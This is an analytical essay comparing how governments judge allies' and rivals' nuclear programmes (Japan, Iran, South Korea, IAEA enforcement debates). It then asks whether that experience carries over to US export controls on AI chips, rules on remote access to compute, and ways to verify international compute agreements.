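A bad record is a fair reason to start with a higher estimate of the risk, since a state can improve its record. Dependence on a guarantor is a different kind of reason. In 1976 the United States had enough leverage over South Korea to make it give up a reprocessing plant, but it had far less over Iran after 1979. An ally's surplus is therefore less dangerous to the United States than the same surplus in a rival's hands. But China has no such leverage over Japan, so this doesn't reassure China about Japan's surplus.

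Christopher Ford defends unequal concern more bluntly in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* (2024). Ford, a senior State Department official for non-proliferation in the first Trump administration, sees little reason to worry about Germany's share in the enrichment company Urenco because, he argues, Germany isn't a source of instability and isn't particularly close to a weapon. Iran worried him because it was close to one and its government had destabilised the Middle East.

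Ford's argument about conduct is stronger than his argument about closeness. A plant that can fuel one large reactor can also make enough uranium for about twenty weapons a year, and Urenco's German plant is much bigger than that. But Germany has no warhead and has shown no sign of wanting one. Trust in the owner doesn't protect the technology from theft, though. According to Hibbs (2011), in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*, the smugglers who supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea were selling centrifuge technology that Pakistan had stolen decades earlier from enrichment programmes in the Netherlands and Germany.

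Still, Ford's two reasons for worrying about Iran could belong to a common standard, because how close a state is to a bomb and how it behaves can be judged for any state. His view of Japan could not, because he welcomes Japan's capacity on the basis of whom it threatens. He suggests that Japan's plutonium might usefully deter Xi Jinping, and that a Japan able to build a bomb is better than one that can't or one that already has. A Chinese official could defend Iran's enrichment in the same way, and Ford complains that Russia and China have become "pro-proliferation" by backing Iran and North Korea.

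### The risks of favouring allies

American allies have often been interested in the bomb. Levite and Dalton list 21 states that explored nuclear weapons without getting them, and ten of these are now American treaty allies outside Latin America. They include Germany and the Netherlands, where Urenco has plants.

Levite and Dalton think that American protection helped persuade several of these states to stop. But protection only has that effect while the ally believes in it. Poland's president has called for a security strategy "based on nuclear potential", and in June 2026 Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from its nuclear energy law. Neither is evidence of a weapons programme, and the Finnish change may have more to do with allied weapons than Finnish ones. Ford concedes that alliances feel less reassuring than they did, and that the superpowers found it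 easier to restrain their allies during the Cold War. This weakens the argument from dependence, because an ally that no longer expects protection has less to lose by defying its protector.

Enrichment and reprocessing plants can also outlast the friendship that made them acceptable. If the United States had let the Shah build reprocessing plants without conditions, Iran's revolutionary government could have inherited them in 1979.

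Other states can also exploit favouritism. Goldschmidt writes that Iran has tried to exploit inconsistencies in how the IAEA handled its breaches and those of Libya, South Korea and Egypt. At a 2009 event described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Deterring Safeguards Violations* (2009), the physicist James Acton noted that the United States had said little in public about South Korea's violations while using international meetings to publicise those of Iran and North Korea.

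This complaint hasn't protected Iran. Only three states voted against reporting it to the Security Council in September 2026. Favouritism may do Washington more harm among its allies. South Korea has cited Japan's permission for years, and an ally's demand for equal treatment is harder to dismiss than an adversary's.

### Judging acts rather than motives

Acton (2009), in *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading*, argues that enforcement should not depend on why a state broke the rules. He says the IAEA doesn't assess intentions and couldn't if it tried. When governments base enforcement on intent, they get stuck arguing about ambiguous activities, and no evidence can settle the argument. They then fail to act, and other states learn that they can probably break the rules without being punished.

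An Iranian experiment with polonium-210 shows the difficulty. Polonium can supply the neutrons that start a bomb's chain reaction, but Iran said it was doing basic research that might one day lead to long-lived batteries. Acton (2008), in *Iran, the IAEA and Intentions*, observes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported Iran's stated motives but left them out of its conclusion. The IAEA found only that Iran's account of the content and scale of the work matched the other evidence, and it stopped treating the question as outstanding. A reader could easily have taken this to mean that the IAEA also accepted Iran's stated motives.

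Acton traces his argument to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The plan would have made national enrichment plants illegal whatever their purpose. Inspectors who found one would have had proof of a violation, because "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal".

The NPT is a much weaker basis for this approach, because it allows enrichment and reprocessing as long as states declare them. Judging acts alone works when a state hides uranium or locks inspectors out, but it doesn't help with a declared surplus, whose owner may not have broken any rule. Someone who followed Acton strictly could not object to Japan's plutonium. As long as Iran declared its 60 per cent enriched uranium and let inspectors measure it, they could object only that the Security Council had forbidden it.

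The obvious objection to Acton's approach is that breaches vary enormously. He raised it himself in Acton (2008), in *NAF Talk on Iran*, where he wrote that a secret centrifuge plant was surely worse than taking a couple of spent fuel pellets for a laboratory experiment, but that it was hard to build a consistent framework for saying so. His later solution was to name the gravest acts in advance. He proposed that governments should presume a state was breaking the ban on making weapons if it did any of these:

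- diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material to an undeclared or uninspected facility
- ended safeguards unilaterally
- failed to declare the construction of an enrichment or reprocessing plant when its safeguards agreement required it

Acton thinks it is virtually impossible to build a bomb without doing at least one of the things on the list. The day after he presented it, the United States revealed Iran's hidden plant at Fordow.

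The list works less well on some older cases. The IAEA found that South Korea had failed to report design information for the "enrichment facilities" where its scientists made 200 mg of enriched uranium. Read literally, Acton's third item would treat that laboratory work as a presumed attempt to make weapons. The far larger plant at Natanz might have escaped that presumption, because Iran arguably didn't have to declare it yet. Somebody would have to decide what counts as a plant, and would probably consider how dangerous the site was.

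In *Defining Noncompliance*, John Carlson, then head of Australia's safeguards office, rejected any mechanical rule for finding a state noncompliant. He worried that if the IAEA's board sent every breach to the Security Council, the finding would lose its force. He wanted the board to consider whether the hidden work could produce fissile material, whether the state meant to scale it up, whether there was a pattern of breaches, and whether the state obstructed inspectors. But he didn't want the board to wait for proof of a weapons plan. If a state had hidden significant material and the purpose wasn't clearly peaceful, he would make the state show that it was.

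This is more sensible than either ignoring context or demanding proof of intent, but it still lets assessors be lenient toward friendly states. In his table of past cases, Carlson entered "no" for South Korea under obstruction. A harsher assessor could have used the same criteria and entered "yes", because South Korea had twice refused inspectors access to its laser laboratory. Carlson may have counted only what South Korea did after the breaches came to light, when it mostly cooperated.

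Ford also objects to fixed formulas. In *Dumbing-Down Iranian Compliance Analysis* he defends a 2005 US government report that inferred a weapons purpose from "warning signs". He adds that analysts should explain their method clearly enough for readers to judge it, since some assessments are better than others.

The board could combine these views by using acts to decide whether a state has broken its agreement, and context to decide what happens next. Goldschmidt has proposed something close to this, in which the Security Council would agree in advance that any state found in non-compliance must suspend enrichment and reprocessing for a time if it doesn't then cooperate fully. Under such a rule, South Korea would have received the formal finding it avoided in 2004, but wouldn't have had to suspend this work as long as it cooperated. Iran would have faced a binding order to suspend it when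 it stopped cooperating. But the plan depends on the Council, where Russia and China have vetoes, and Ford can't imagine either of them now allowing the kind of pressure the Council once put on Iran.

### Attempts at a common rule

In *Remarks at the National Defense University*, President George W. Bush (2004) proposed a rule that didn't require judging a state's intentions. He said that states such as Iran and North Korea were exploiting a loophole in the NPT by making bomb material under cover of civilian programmes. He asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group, then 40 countries, to refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing equipment to any state that didn't already have full-scale, working plants. In return, exporters would ensure that states renouncing both technologies could buy reactor fuel at a reasonable price.

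The proposal applied the same terms to all buyers, whether friends or enemies, but it would have permanently favoured states that already had plants over those that did not. Japan was already in the favoured group. South Korea would have stayed in the other group, along with states that had cheated, however well it behaved.

According to Hibbs, nearly every other member of the suppliers' group objected, and the United States gave up on the ban in 2008. The group agreed on criteria instead in 2011. A buyer must belong to the NPT and comply with it, accept inspection of all its nuclear material, and have no unresolved breaches reported by the IAEA. It must also meet safety standards, report on its export controls and agree not to pass the technology on without the supplier's consent. The rule on the Additional Protocol has the exception that suits Brazil. Under the wording reproduced by EDAM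 (2012), a Turkish think tank, these are minimum conditions, so a supplier can still refuse a buyer that meets all of them.

Under an earlier draft, suppliers were to consider whether the buyer had a "credible and coherent rationale" for wanting the technology, and whether its region was stable. Turkey objected that such tests were subjective, and the group removed them. It then added a clause letting each supplier consider any relevant factors at its own discretion. Hibbs thinks the change made no practical difference. But it may have made bias harder to spot, because when a supplier has to say why a plan isn't credible, other governments can check its reasons.

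In one case, the group did hold a friend to the criteria. In 2008 it exempted India, which has never joined the NPT, from its general trade restrictions at the request of the United States, France and Russia. But the exemption didn't cover enrichment and reprocessing, and in 2011 many members refused to drop the NPT requirement despite Indian objections. Refusing was fairly easy, though, since members almost never sell this technology to anyone who doesn't already have it. The criteria also can't stop a state from designing its own centrifuges, as Brazil did, or buying them from smugglers, as Iran did.

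### Inspections tailored to each state

The IAEA has been moving away from inspecting all similar plants the same way. Its older system set targets for how soon inspectors should detect missing material, based on how quickly a state could turn that material into a weapon. Inspectors now also evaluate each state's nuclear activities as a whole and adjust their work accordingly.

The older system treated states more equally, but it detected few violations. Roberts finds that in the four best-known cases of illicit nuclear activity, the agency appeared to meet its formal targets while the states were breaking the rules. It detected the violations only in North Korea. Inspectors who spend their time checking declared plants on a fixed schedule will probably miss an undeclared plant somewhere else.

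But Roberts also warns that judging whole states could make inspection more political and would be hard for the agency to do fairly across very different countries. A rich state with an experienced bureaucracy files complete reports, but a poorer one may leave things out because its officials are inexperienced, and inspectors could mistake the omissions for concealment.

Russia's complaint is harsher. Its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, says the agency's politicised use of safeguards undermines its impartiality, according to Press TV's *IAEA’s politicized use of safeguards undermines its impartiality* (2026). He was talking about the treatment of countries such as Iran rather than tailored inspection itself. But tailoring makes the accusation easier to believe, because the agency must decide how closely to inspect a state before it knows what it will find.

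Russia backs Iran, so it has its own reasons to say this, and the record only partly supports the claim. IAEA inspectors pressed South Korea, an American ally, until its experiments became known, but the governments on the agency's board then dropped the matter. An Arms Control Association article similarly reports that the inspectors are widely thought competent and impartial, and that criticism has concentrated on the board.

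Tailoring inspections to each state is easiest to defend when it depends on things the state can change, such as how much plutonium it separates or whether it answers questions. The agency could publish the factors it uses and how much each counts. States would then know how to get fewer inspections, but a cheating state would also learn where inspectors were least likely to look.

### Levite and Dalton's three tests

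Inspectors normally check whether a state's declarations are correct and complete. Levite and Dalton propose three more tests, which they call compatibility, cohesion and consistency. The comparison below applies these tests to Japan and Iran.

| Test | Japan | Iran, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility: whether the scale and timing of the work fit its stated purpose | Poor: 63 years' supply of plutonium at the planned rate of use, and a plant due to add more | Worse: almost no civilian use for uranium at 60 per cent |
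| Cohesion: whether separate activities add up to a known route to a bomb | Partly: plutonium and space rockets, but no known warhead work | Largely: enrichment, missiles and warhead research, most of it before 2004 |
| Consistency: whether the programme has the usual features of civilian nuclear work, such as safety and liability rules | Good: power companies own most of the plutonium and publish plans for it | Mixed: an ordinary power station at Bushehr, but an enrichment plant hidden in a mountain |

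Iran does worse than Japan on all three tests, and that result doesn't depend on Japan's alliance with the United States. An honest assessor would still have to tell Japan that its plutonium fails the first test.

The other two tests depend more on the assessor. A Chinese analyst could count Japan's space rockets as part of a route to a bomb, while an American would probably see a space programme. Iran's decision to build Fordow inside a mountain looks military, but Iran said it feared an attack, and it was later attacked. The tests also include no rule for weighing a failure on one against a pass on another. Levite and Dalton accept that almost any method will be subjective, even when the experts are well informed and acting in good faith.

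### More capacity, more openness

Levite and Dalton's other main proposal is to make obligations grow with capacity. States that make significant amounts of fissile material would have to show a commercial need for it. Enriching uranium above 20 per cent or separating plutonium would bring special transparency requirements, and stocks would have to stay within agreed limits. States that neither enriched uranium nor reprocessed spent fuel would get easier access to nuclear technology and face fewer demands for reassurance.

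They don't suggest a figure for the limits. Suppose governments chose five years' use, which would allow for the four years that plutonium from Rokkasho, Japan's new reprocessing plant, should take to reach a power station. Japan plans to load about 0.7 tonnes this year, so its limit would be:

5 × 0.7 = 3.5 tonnes

Japan's total plutonium stock is about thirteen times that, and the part kept in Japan is nearly three times. Iran turned about 2 kg of its uranium enriched to 60 per cent into targets for medical isotopes. Even if it needed that much every year, it had 44 times the 10 kg it would use in five years. Both states would be over the limit, but both could get back under it, Iran by diluting its uranium and Japan by burning plutonium faster or not separating more.

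A need-based rule would change how Washington treats its allies. South Korea, with its many reactors, could easily show a need for enrichment, but it would have trouble justifying pyroprocessing until it had fast reactors to use the product. Japan, which for decades has had American consent to reprocess spent fuel, would have to explain why its Rokkasho reprocessing plant should open before more of its reactors can burn plutonium.

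Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a need. Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023, so if only domestic demand counted, its enrichment plant would look as unnecessary as Natanz. Urenco, which runs the German plant, has foreign customers, and a sensible rule would count them. Future reactors are harder to assess, because Iran always said it was planning more. Governments could count only reactors under construction and signed fuel contracts. That would stop a state from justifying a plant with reactors it might never build, but it would also favour established exporters, since few customers sign contracts with a plant that doesn't exist yet.

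Even a perfect measure of how much enriched uranium a country needs wouldn't show how dangerous its plant could be. A South Korean plant that met a tenth of the country's demand would easily pass a test of need, yet it could make enough uranium for dozens of weapons a year. Openness helps inspectors notice if a state starts making weapons material. Other governments would still have to judge whether they could respond in time, and their answers would depend on where they are and whom they trust.

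Getting states to agree on a rule may be harder than writing it. Levite and Dalton think it inconceivable that states without nuclear weapons will accept new restrictions while disarmament is deadlocked, so they would offer rewards and present the rules as universal. They also expect fierce resistance to case-by-case deals that seem to favour one power's allies. The mood at the IAEA in Vienna is already poor, and its annual General Conference in September 2026 failed to adopt any of its five traditional resolutions, according to Russia's mission there (RIA Novosti, 2026).

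Levite and Dalton suggest that advanced nuclear states go first by voluntarily accepting extra reassurance measures. Japan could do this by keeping Rokkasho closed until it had enough reactors to use the plutonium. That would make it easier for Washington to tell Iran that its uranium must match its needs.

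## How do governments treat AI computing power held by allies and by rivals?

Nuclear suppliers spent years arguing over a common rule for selling enrichment technology. The United States mostly writes the rules for AI chips alone, because American companies design the leading chips. Its rules already depend heavily on who owns the chips or the company renting them.

Compute is the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI systems. An AI chip mainly multiplies large grids of numbers very quickly, and it does the same arithmetic whether the numbers describe tomorrow's weather, a customer's shopping history or a radar image. Chips therefore have no equivalent of the difference between uranium enriched to 4 per cent and to 90 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, called AI a "quintessential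 dual-use technology" in a 2024 rule on data centres.

Officials measure chips by their total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For Nvidia's H200:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Users don't have to own the chips or live near them. A company in Beijing can rent a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result. An export rule based only on where the chips are will not cover this.

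### The three tiers of January 2025

In the Biden administration's last week, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which sorted the world's countries into three groups.

| Tier | Who was in it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and Germany | No limit on quantity for companies based there |
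| Middle | Most other countries, including Brazil, India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | National limits equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips up to 2027, with more for approved companies |
| Bottom | China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including Iran, Russia and North Korea | Effectively barred |

Japan and South Korea were in the same tier, although the United States has let Japan but not South Korea reprocess spent nuclear fuel. Poland and Portugal belong to NATO but were in the middle tier with countries that have no American defence treaty. Alliance therefore helped a country get into the top tier but didn't guarantee it a place.

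The trade-law summary *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives the stated aim as keeping advanced AI from "malicious actors" while supplying anybody willing to accept security conditions. By meeting those conditions, a data-centre company could get better terms than its country had. The conditions, which CustomsMobile still listed in August 2026, included a good record or a credible plan on physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. The company also had to show respect for human rights and have no ties to the military or intelligence bodies that American export rules restrict.

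None of this took effect. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, according to a later note in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Industry and some American allies had protested. The formal repeal came only in November 2026.

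### Deals with the Gulf and Pax Silica

The Gulf states got chips by bargaining. In May 2025 the Trump administration and the UAE agreed on a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. By the White House's account, the UAE promised to pay for American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones to keep chips from reaching others. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements.

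Neither country has a defence treaty with the United States like Japan's. They earned trust by accepting security conditions, and G42 had already removed Chinese equipment from its systems to ease American worries. But the investment probably mattered too, as investment seems to have when Washington changed its position on South Korean enrichment that autumn.

Pax Silica, a partnership that the US State Department launched in December 2025, rewards countries for their control over supply. It covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals to chip factories and data centres. The founding signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia, and the UAE, Qatar and India joined early in 2026. Japan makes much of the equipment and material that chip factories need, and South Korea makes most of the memory used in AI chips, so the United States needs them about as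 much as they need American designs.

The partnership declares shared aims but gives its members no right to buy chips. Within a year, the United States put Singapore, a member, on a list of countries likely to let chips reach China.

### Chips that a rival could rent

That list is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. The rule's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting what they can't freely buy. (It calls AI "super intelligence" throughout, because a presidential order changed the official term.)

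American controls already depended partly on who owned the chips. A licence requirement dating from 2023 covers companies with headquarters in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that it also covers their subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a Chinese company could still rent chips that someone else owned.

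Now an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that supplies a significant amount of compute to such companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total TPP of 12 million, in one data centre or several linked ones. In H200 chips, that is:

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 758

Published training figures give some idea of what 758 chips can do. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took 30.8 million hours on H100 chips, which have the same TPP. 758 chips would need more than four and a half years to do that. But the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using only about 2.8 million hours on similar chips for its V3 model later that year, which 758 chips could finish in about five months. The threshold therefore makes it very hard to rent enough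 compute for the largest models, but a developer that needs much less compute could still train a model within it. A company could apparently also rent a smaller amount from each of several unconnected data centres.

The rule also applies after the sale. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence if it later starts renting large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company, even if it had no part in the original export. The United States has similar consent rights over nuclear fuel it has supplied. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case rather than ban these rentals completely.

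The rule affects friendly countries most directly through its list of places with a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sending advanced chips to any of them now requires a licence, including Thailand and Brazil, which belong to defence pacts with the United States. BIS restricted all five countries' access because China might obtain the chips through them. It doesn't accuse any of the five of planning to misuse the chips itself.

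American-owned companies in those five countries don't need the new licence, as long as the exporter reports the sales. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian competitor would need. The security argument for this is that American courts can punish the American company. But the exemption also gives that company a commercial advantage, and it makes ownership and reporting matter more here than how friendly the host country is with the United States.

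BIS also threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse status under American export rules for countries that tolerate evasion. The suspicion is partly based on fact. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that people are smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

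### What the United States still sells to China

Washington hasn't simply cut its main rival off. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January lets companies apply to sell China some advanced chips, including the H200, which is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Sellers have to show, among other things, that:

- the sales won't take factory capacity away from American customers
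- shipments of the product to China and Macau stay at or below half of what American customers receive
- the buyer will screen the people who use the chips remotely

An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security asks for a list of remote users that are based in China, Iran, Russia or five other places, or have parent companies there.

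Under these terms, if American customers received 100,000 H200s, up to 50,000 could go to China, about 66 times the number that triggers the rental rule. Every sale still needs a licence, and by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under the scheme, according to Faisal. But given the quantities allowed, officials seem to have been willing to accept a considerable amount of Chinese compute if they could choose the chips and see who used them.

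Nvidia has long made a strategic argument for selling, that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Dependence did give Washington leverage over South Korea's reactors in the 1970s. But Washington also had a financial reason to sell. When President Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, he said that 25 per cent would go to the United States. That payment does not stop a Chinese laboratory from using the chips for military work.

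### Congress wants stricter rules

Many members of Congress think these controls are too loose. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The campaign for tighter controls gained support in November, after it emerged that US authorities suspected a businesswoman linked to Huang of spying for China. The Speaker of the House then said a consensus was growing for limits on chip exports, The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported.

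By Faisal's account, congressional leaders have agreed to put three measures into the defence bill:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
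- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give partner governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

The last approval came on 3 December from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this a "significant endorsement". The measures aren't law yet. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of them will pass at up to 65 per cent. The president will find it hard to veto them because the same bill contains military spending he wants.

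The Chip Security Act comes closest of the three to a common standard. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes a House committee version from March, which covers any listed chip exported "to or within a foreign country". Under that wording, a data centre in Japan would need the same kind of safeguard as one in Malaysia. The government would have up to a year to impose the requirement, which Rehman considers much too slow.

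The MATCH Act places a different demand on allies, which is to limit the help their companies give China in making chips. ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan could help China make chips that no American export licence would cover, though Washington does not fear Dutch or Japanese AI models themselves. Control over supply makes both countries valuable partners but also exposes their companies to American pressure. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China, and negotiators have already softened the bill for its sake. The company would now need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so.

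### Beijing's account

The Chinese government describes these measures as an attempt to hold China back. On 17 November Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the rental rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He said the United States had overstretched the idea of national security, interfered in normal trade between China and other countries, and unjustifiably suppressed China's high-tech industries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule went against a consensus between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Beijing had already denounced the bills in Congress in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to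 global supply chains* (2026).

American officials give a military reason. The November rule says that rented compute could train models that support military and intelligence work, and mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. This reason is more believable because an exemption still lets Chinese companies rent as much compute as they like for commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users. These are enormous businesses, and a government that only wanted to damage Chinese industry would hardly have spared them. The exemption will be awkward to enforce, though, since chips rented for recommending videos can also train a language model.

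Some evidence also supports Beijing's complaint about commercial rivalry. The January rule protects American customers' place in the queue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), calls the United States the global leader in the technology and promises to promote its adoption worldwide. Morrison Foerster, a law firm with no obvious reason to take Beijing's side, describes the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for civilian as well as military purposes. Whatever officials intend, it is hard to restrict the military use of general-purpose chips without also restricting civilian use.

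China has its own security fears about American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited calls in Congress for tracking features on exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking or checking compulsory, which would reassure American officials about chips in China but worry the chips' Chinese owners.

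China talks about American computing power very differently from Japan's plutonium, which it describes by the number of warheads it could make and wants inspected more closely. In their November statements, neither ministry mentioned how much computing power the United States has or what the American military might do with it. They complained only that China couldn't get more. Chinese military planners may still worry about American data centres, but China wants to buy these chips, and it would be harder to demand access to them as ordinary commercial goods while warning that they were dangerous in American hands.

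## Does the nuclear experience carry over to AI computing power?

The nuclear experience carries over only in part. An inspector in Japan can measure the plutonium, divide it by 8 kg and compare the total with what the reactors will burn. An inspector in a data centre can also count the chips, but has no agreed figure to divide the count by and no fixed demand to compare the total with.

### No weapon's worth, and no obvious surplus

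Developers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals for international agreements that would ban training runs above a certain size. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The disagreement over how much plutonium a bomb takes is much smaller. The IAEA's official figure is 8 kg, and its critics want to cut that by a factor of about eight.

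An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. If it manages 40 per cent of that in practice, 10,000 of them can do:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second

They would reach the lowest proposed limit in about three days and the highest in about eight years.

Crossing one of these compute limits doesn't produce a weapon either. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP but accept that compute is only an indirect guide to risk. A bomb still needs about as much plutonium as it did decades ago, but they expect any fixed compute limit to go out of date because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. They therefore want an expert panel to revise the limit.

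Civilian need for compute is just as hard to estimate. A large reactor uses about 20 tonnes of fuel a year and could not use 200, but a company with twice as many chips can serve more customers, let its models work longer on each question, or run experiments it previously lacked the chips for. So nobody can calculate how many years a country's supply of compute would last, as analysts can for Japan's plutonium. The closest equivalent to a surplus is a warehouse of idle chips, which would be odd to keep because chips lose value as newer ones come out.

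A data centre can also change its work without changing its hardware. The same chips can answer shoppers' questions in the afternoon and train a military model that night. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. Under a 1987 treaty, they distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Inspectors have no such measurement for what an AI model might do.

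### Alliance: leverage over the next shipment

South Korea gave up its French reprocessing plant in 1976 partly because it depended on American help for its power reactors. A reactor eventually stops without fresh fuel, but a chip keeps working for years after delivery, whatever the buyer's government does, and the seller can't recall it. The United States can refuse the next shipment, which gives it leverage over a country that wants to keep up with the best models, but much less over one that already owns enough chips for its plans.

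In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) liken advanced chips to enriched uranium. They suggest extending the supplier's leverage with chips that stop working properly unless their owner periodically renews a licence. This would make a data centre more like a reactor that needs refuelling.

The scheme depends on chips that their owners can't tamper with. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think existing chips are probably not secure enough against a capable state with physical access to them. Buyers might not want such chips anyway. China has already questioned Nvidia over possible backdoors, and an ally might also hesitate to run its hospitals and banks on hardware that Washington could switch off.

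The American nuclear guarantee gives Japan a reason not to build a bomb. The United States has no similar bargain with its allies over AI, since it wants them to buy and use American chips. An alliance with the United States is therefore decent evidence about whom a country's AI might be used against, but weak evidence about how powerful that AI will be.

### Past conduct: almost no record to check

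The IAEA can compare decades of declarations with what its inspectors found. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of the millions of AI chips already in use. Without a duty to declare chips, a government can't build a record of honest or dishonest declarations. The smuggling of Nvidia chips into China is evidence about the smugglers, and perhaps about how hard Chinese officials look for them, but it doesn't show that China broke a promise, as Iran did when it failed to declare uranium.

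Observers will probably judge whether a state is open about its AI chips by its record in another field. Japan has published its plutonium holdings since 1994, which is some reason to expect it to report its chips honestly. But this is a weak reason, because private companies would own most of the chips and a different part of the government would be responsible for them.

With AI, it isn't even clear whose conduct should count, because companies lead its development, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that when Chinese military researchers assessed AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by Google's DeepMind, they consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Chinese planners still think this way, a reckless American company could damage its government's reputation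 in Beijing, but a careful one might do little to improve it.

Patell and Guest mainly ask how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A reputation for restraint would help, but they see two problems with relying on it. A state may have behaved well only because it lacked the power to do otherwise. Its intentions may also change, because new people take office or because the same people become more ambitious as their power grows. Both problems apply to plutonium too, but they are worse for AI if it could give one country far more power than any government has had, because that country's past conduct would then have taken place in a very different situation.

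A record has to start somewhere, however. Declarations of chips made now would be useful in ten years even if they reassured nobody today.

### Openness: what inspectors could check

Scher and Thiergart examine three things governments might want to verify: where AI chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether a model's test results are authentic.

The location of declared chips is the easiest thing to verify. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, using existing technology. A more advanced method would have each chip answer signals from servers around the world. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 km away, because light covers only 3,000 km in that time and the signal has to travel there and back. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who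 extracted the key could make a different chip answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure versions of this method were at least two years away.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. One approach resembles the bookkeeping at a reprocessing plant. The operator logs all the work, inspectors rerun a sample of it in a data centre that both sides trust, and then they check whether the unexplained time is long enough for a forbidden training run. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days and inspectors can't account for 10 per cent of the time:

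10,000 × 24 × 30 × 0.10 = 720,000 chip-hours

At the same speed as before, this gap is enough for about 10²⁴ FLOP. It could hide a whole run at the lowest proposed limit, but only a thousandth of one at the highest. Inspectors at Rokkasho will have a similar problem with plutonium stuck in the pipes, but they know how many kilograms matter.

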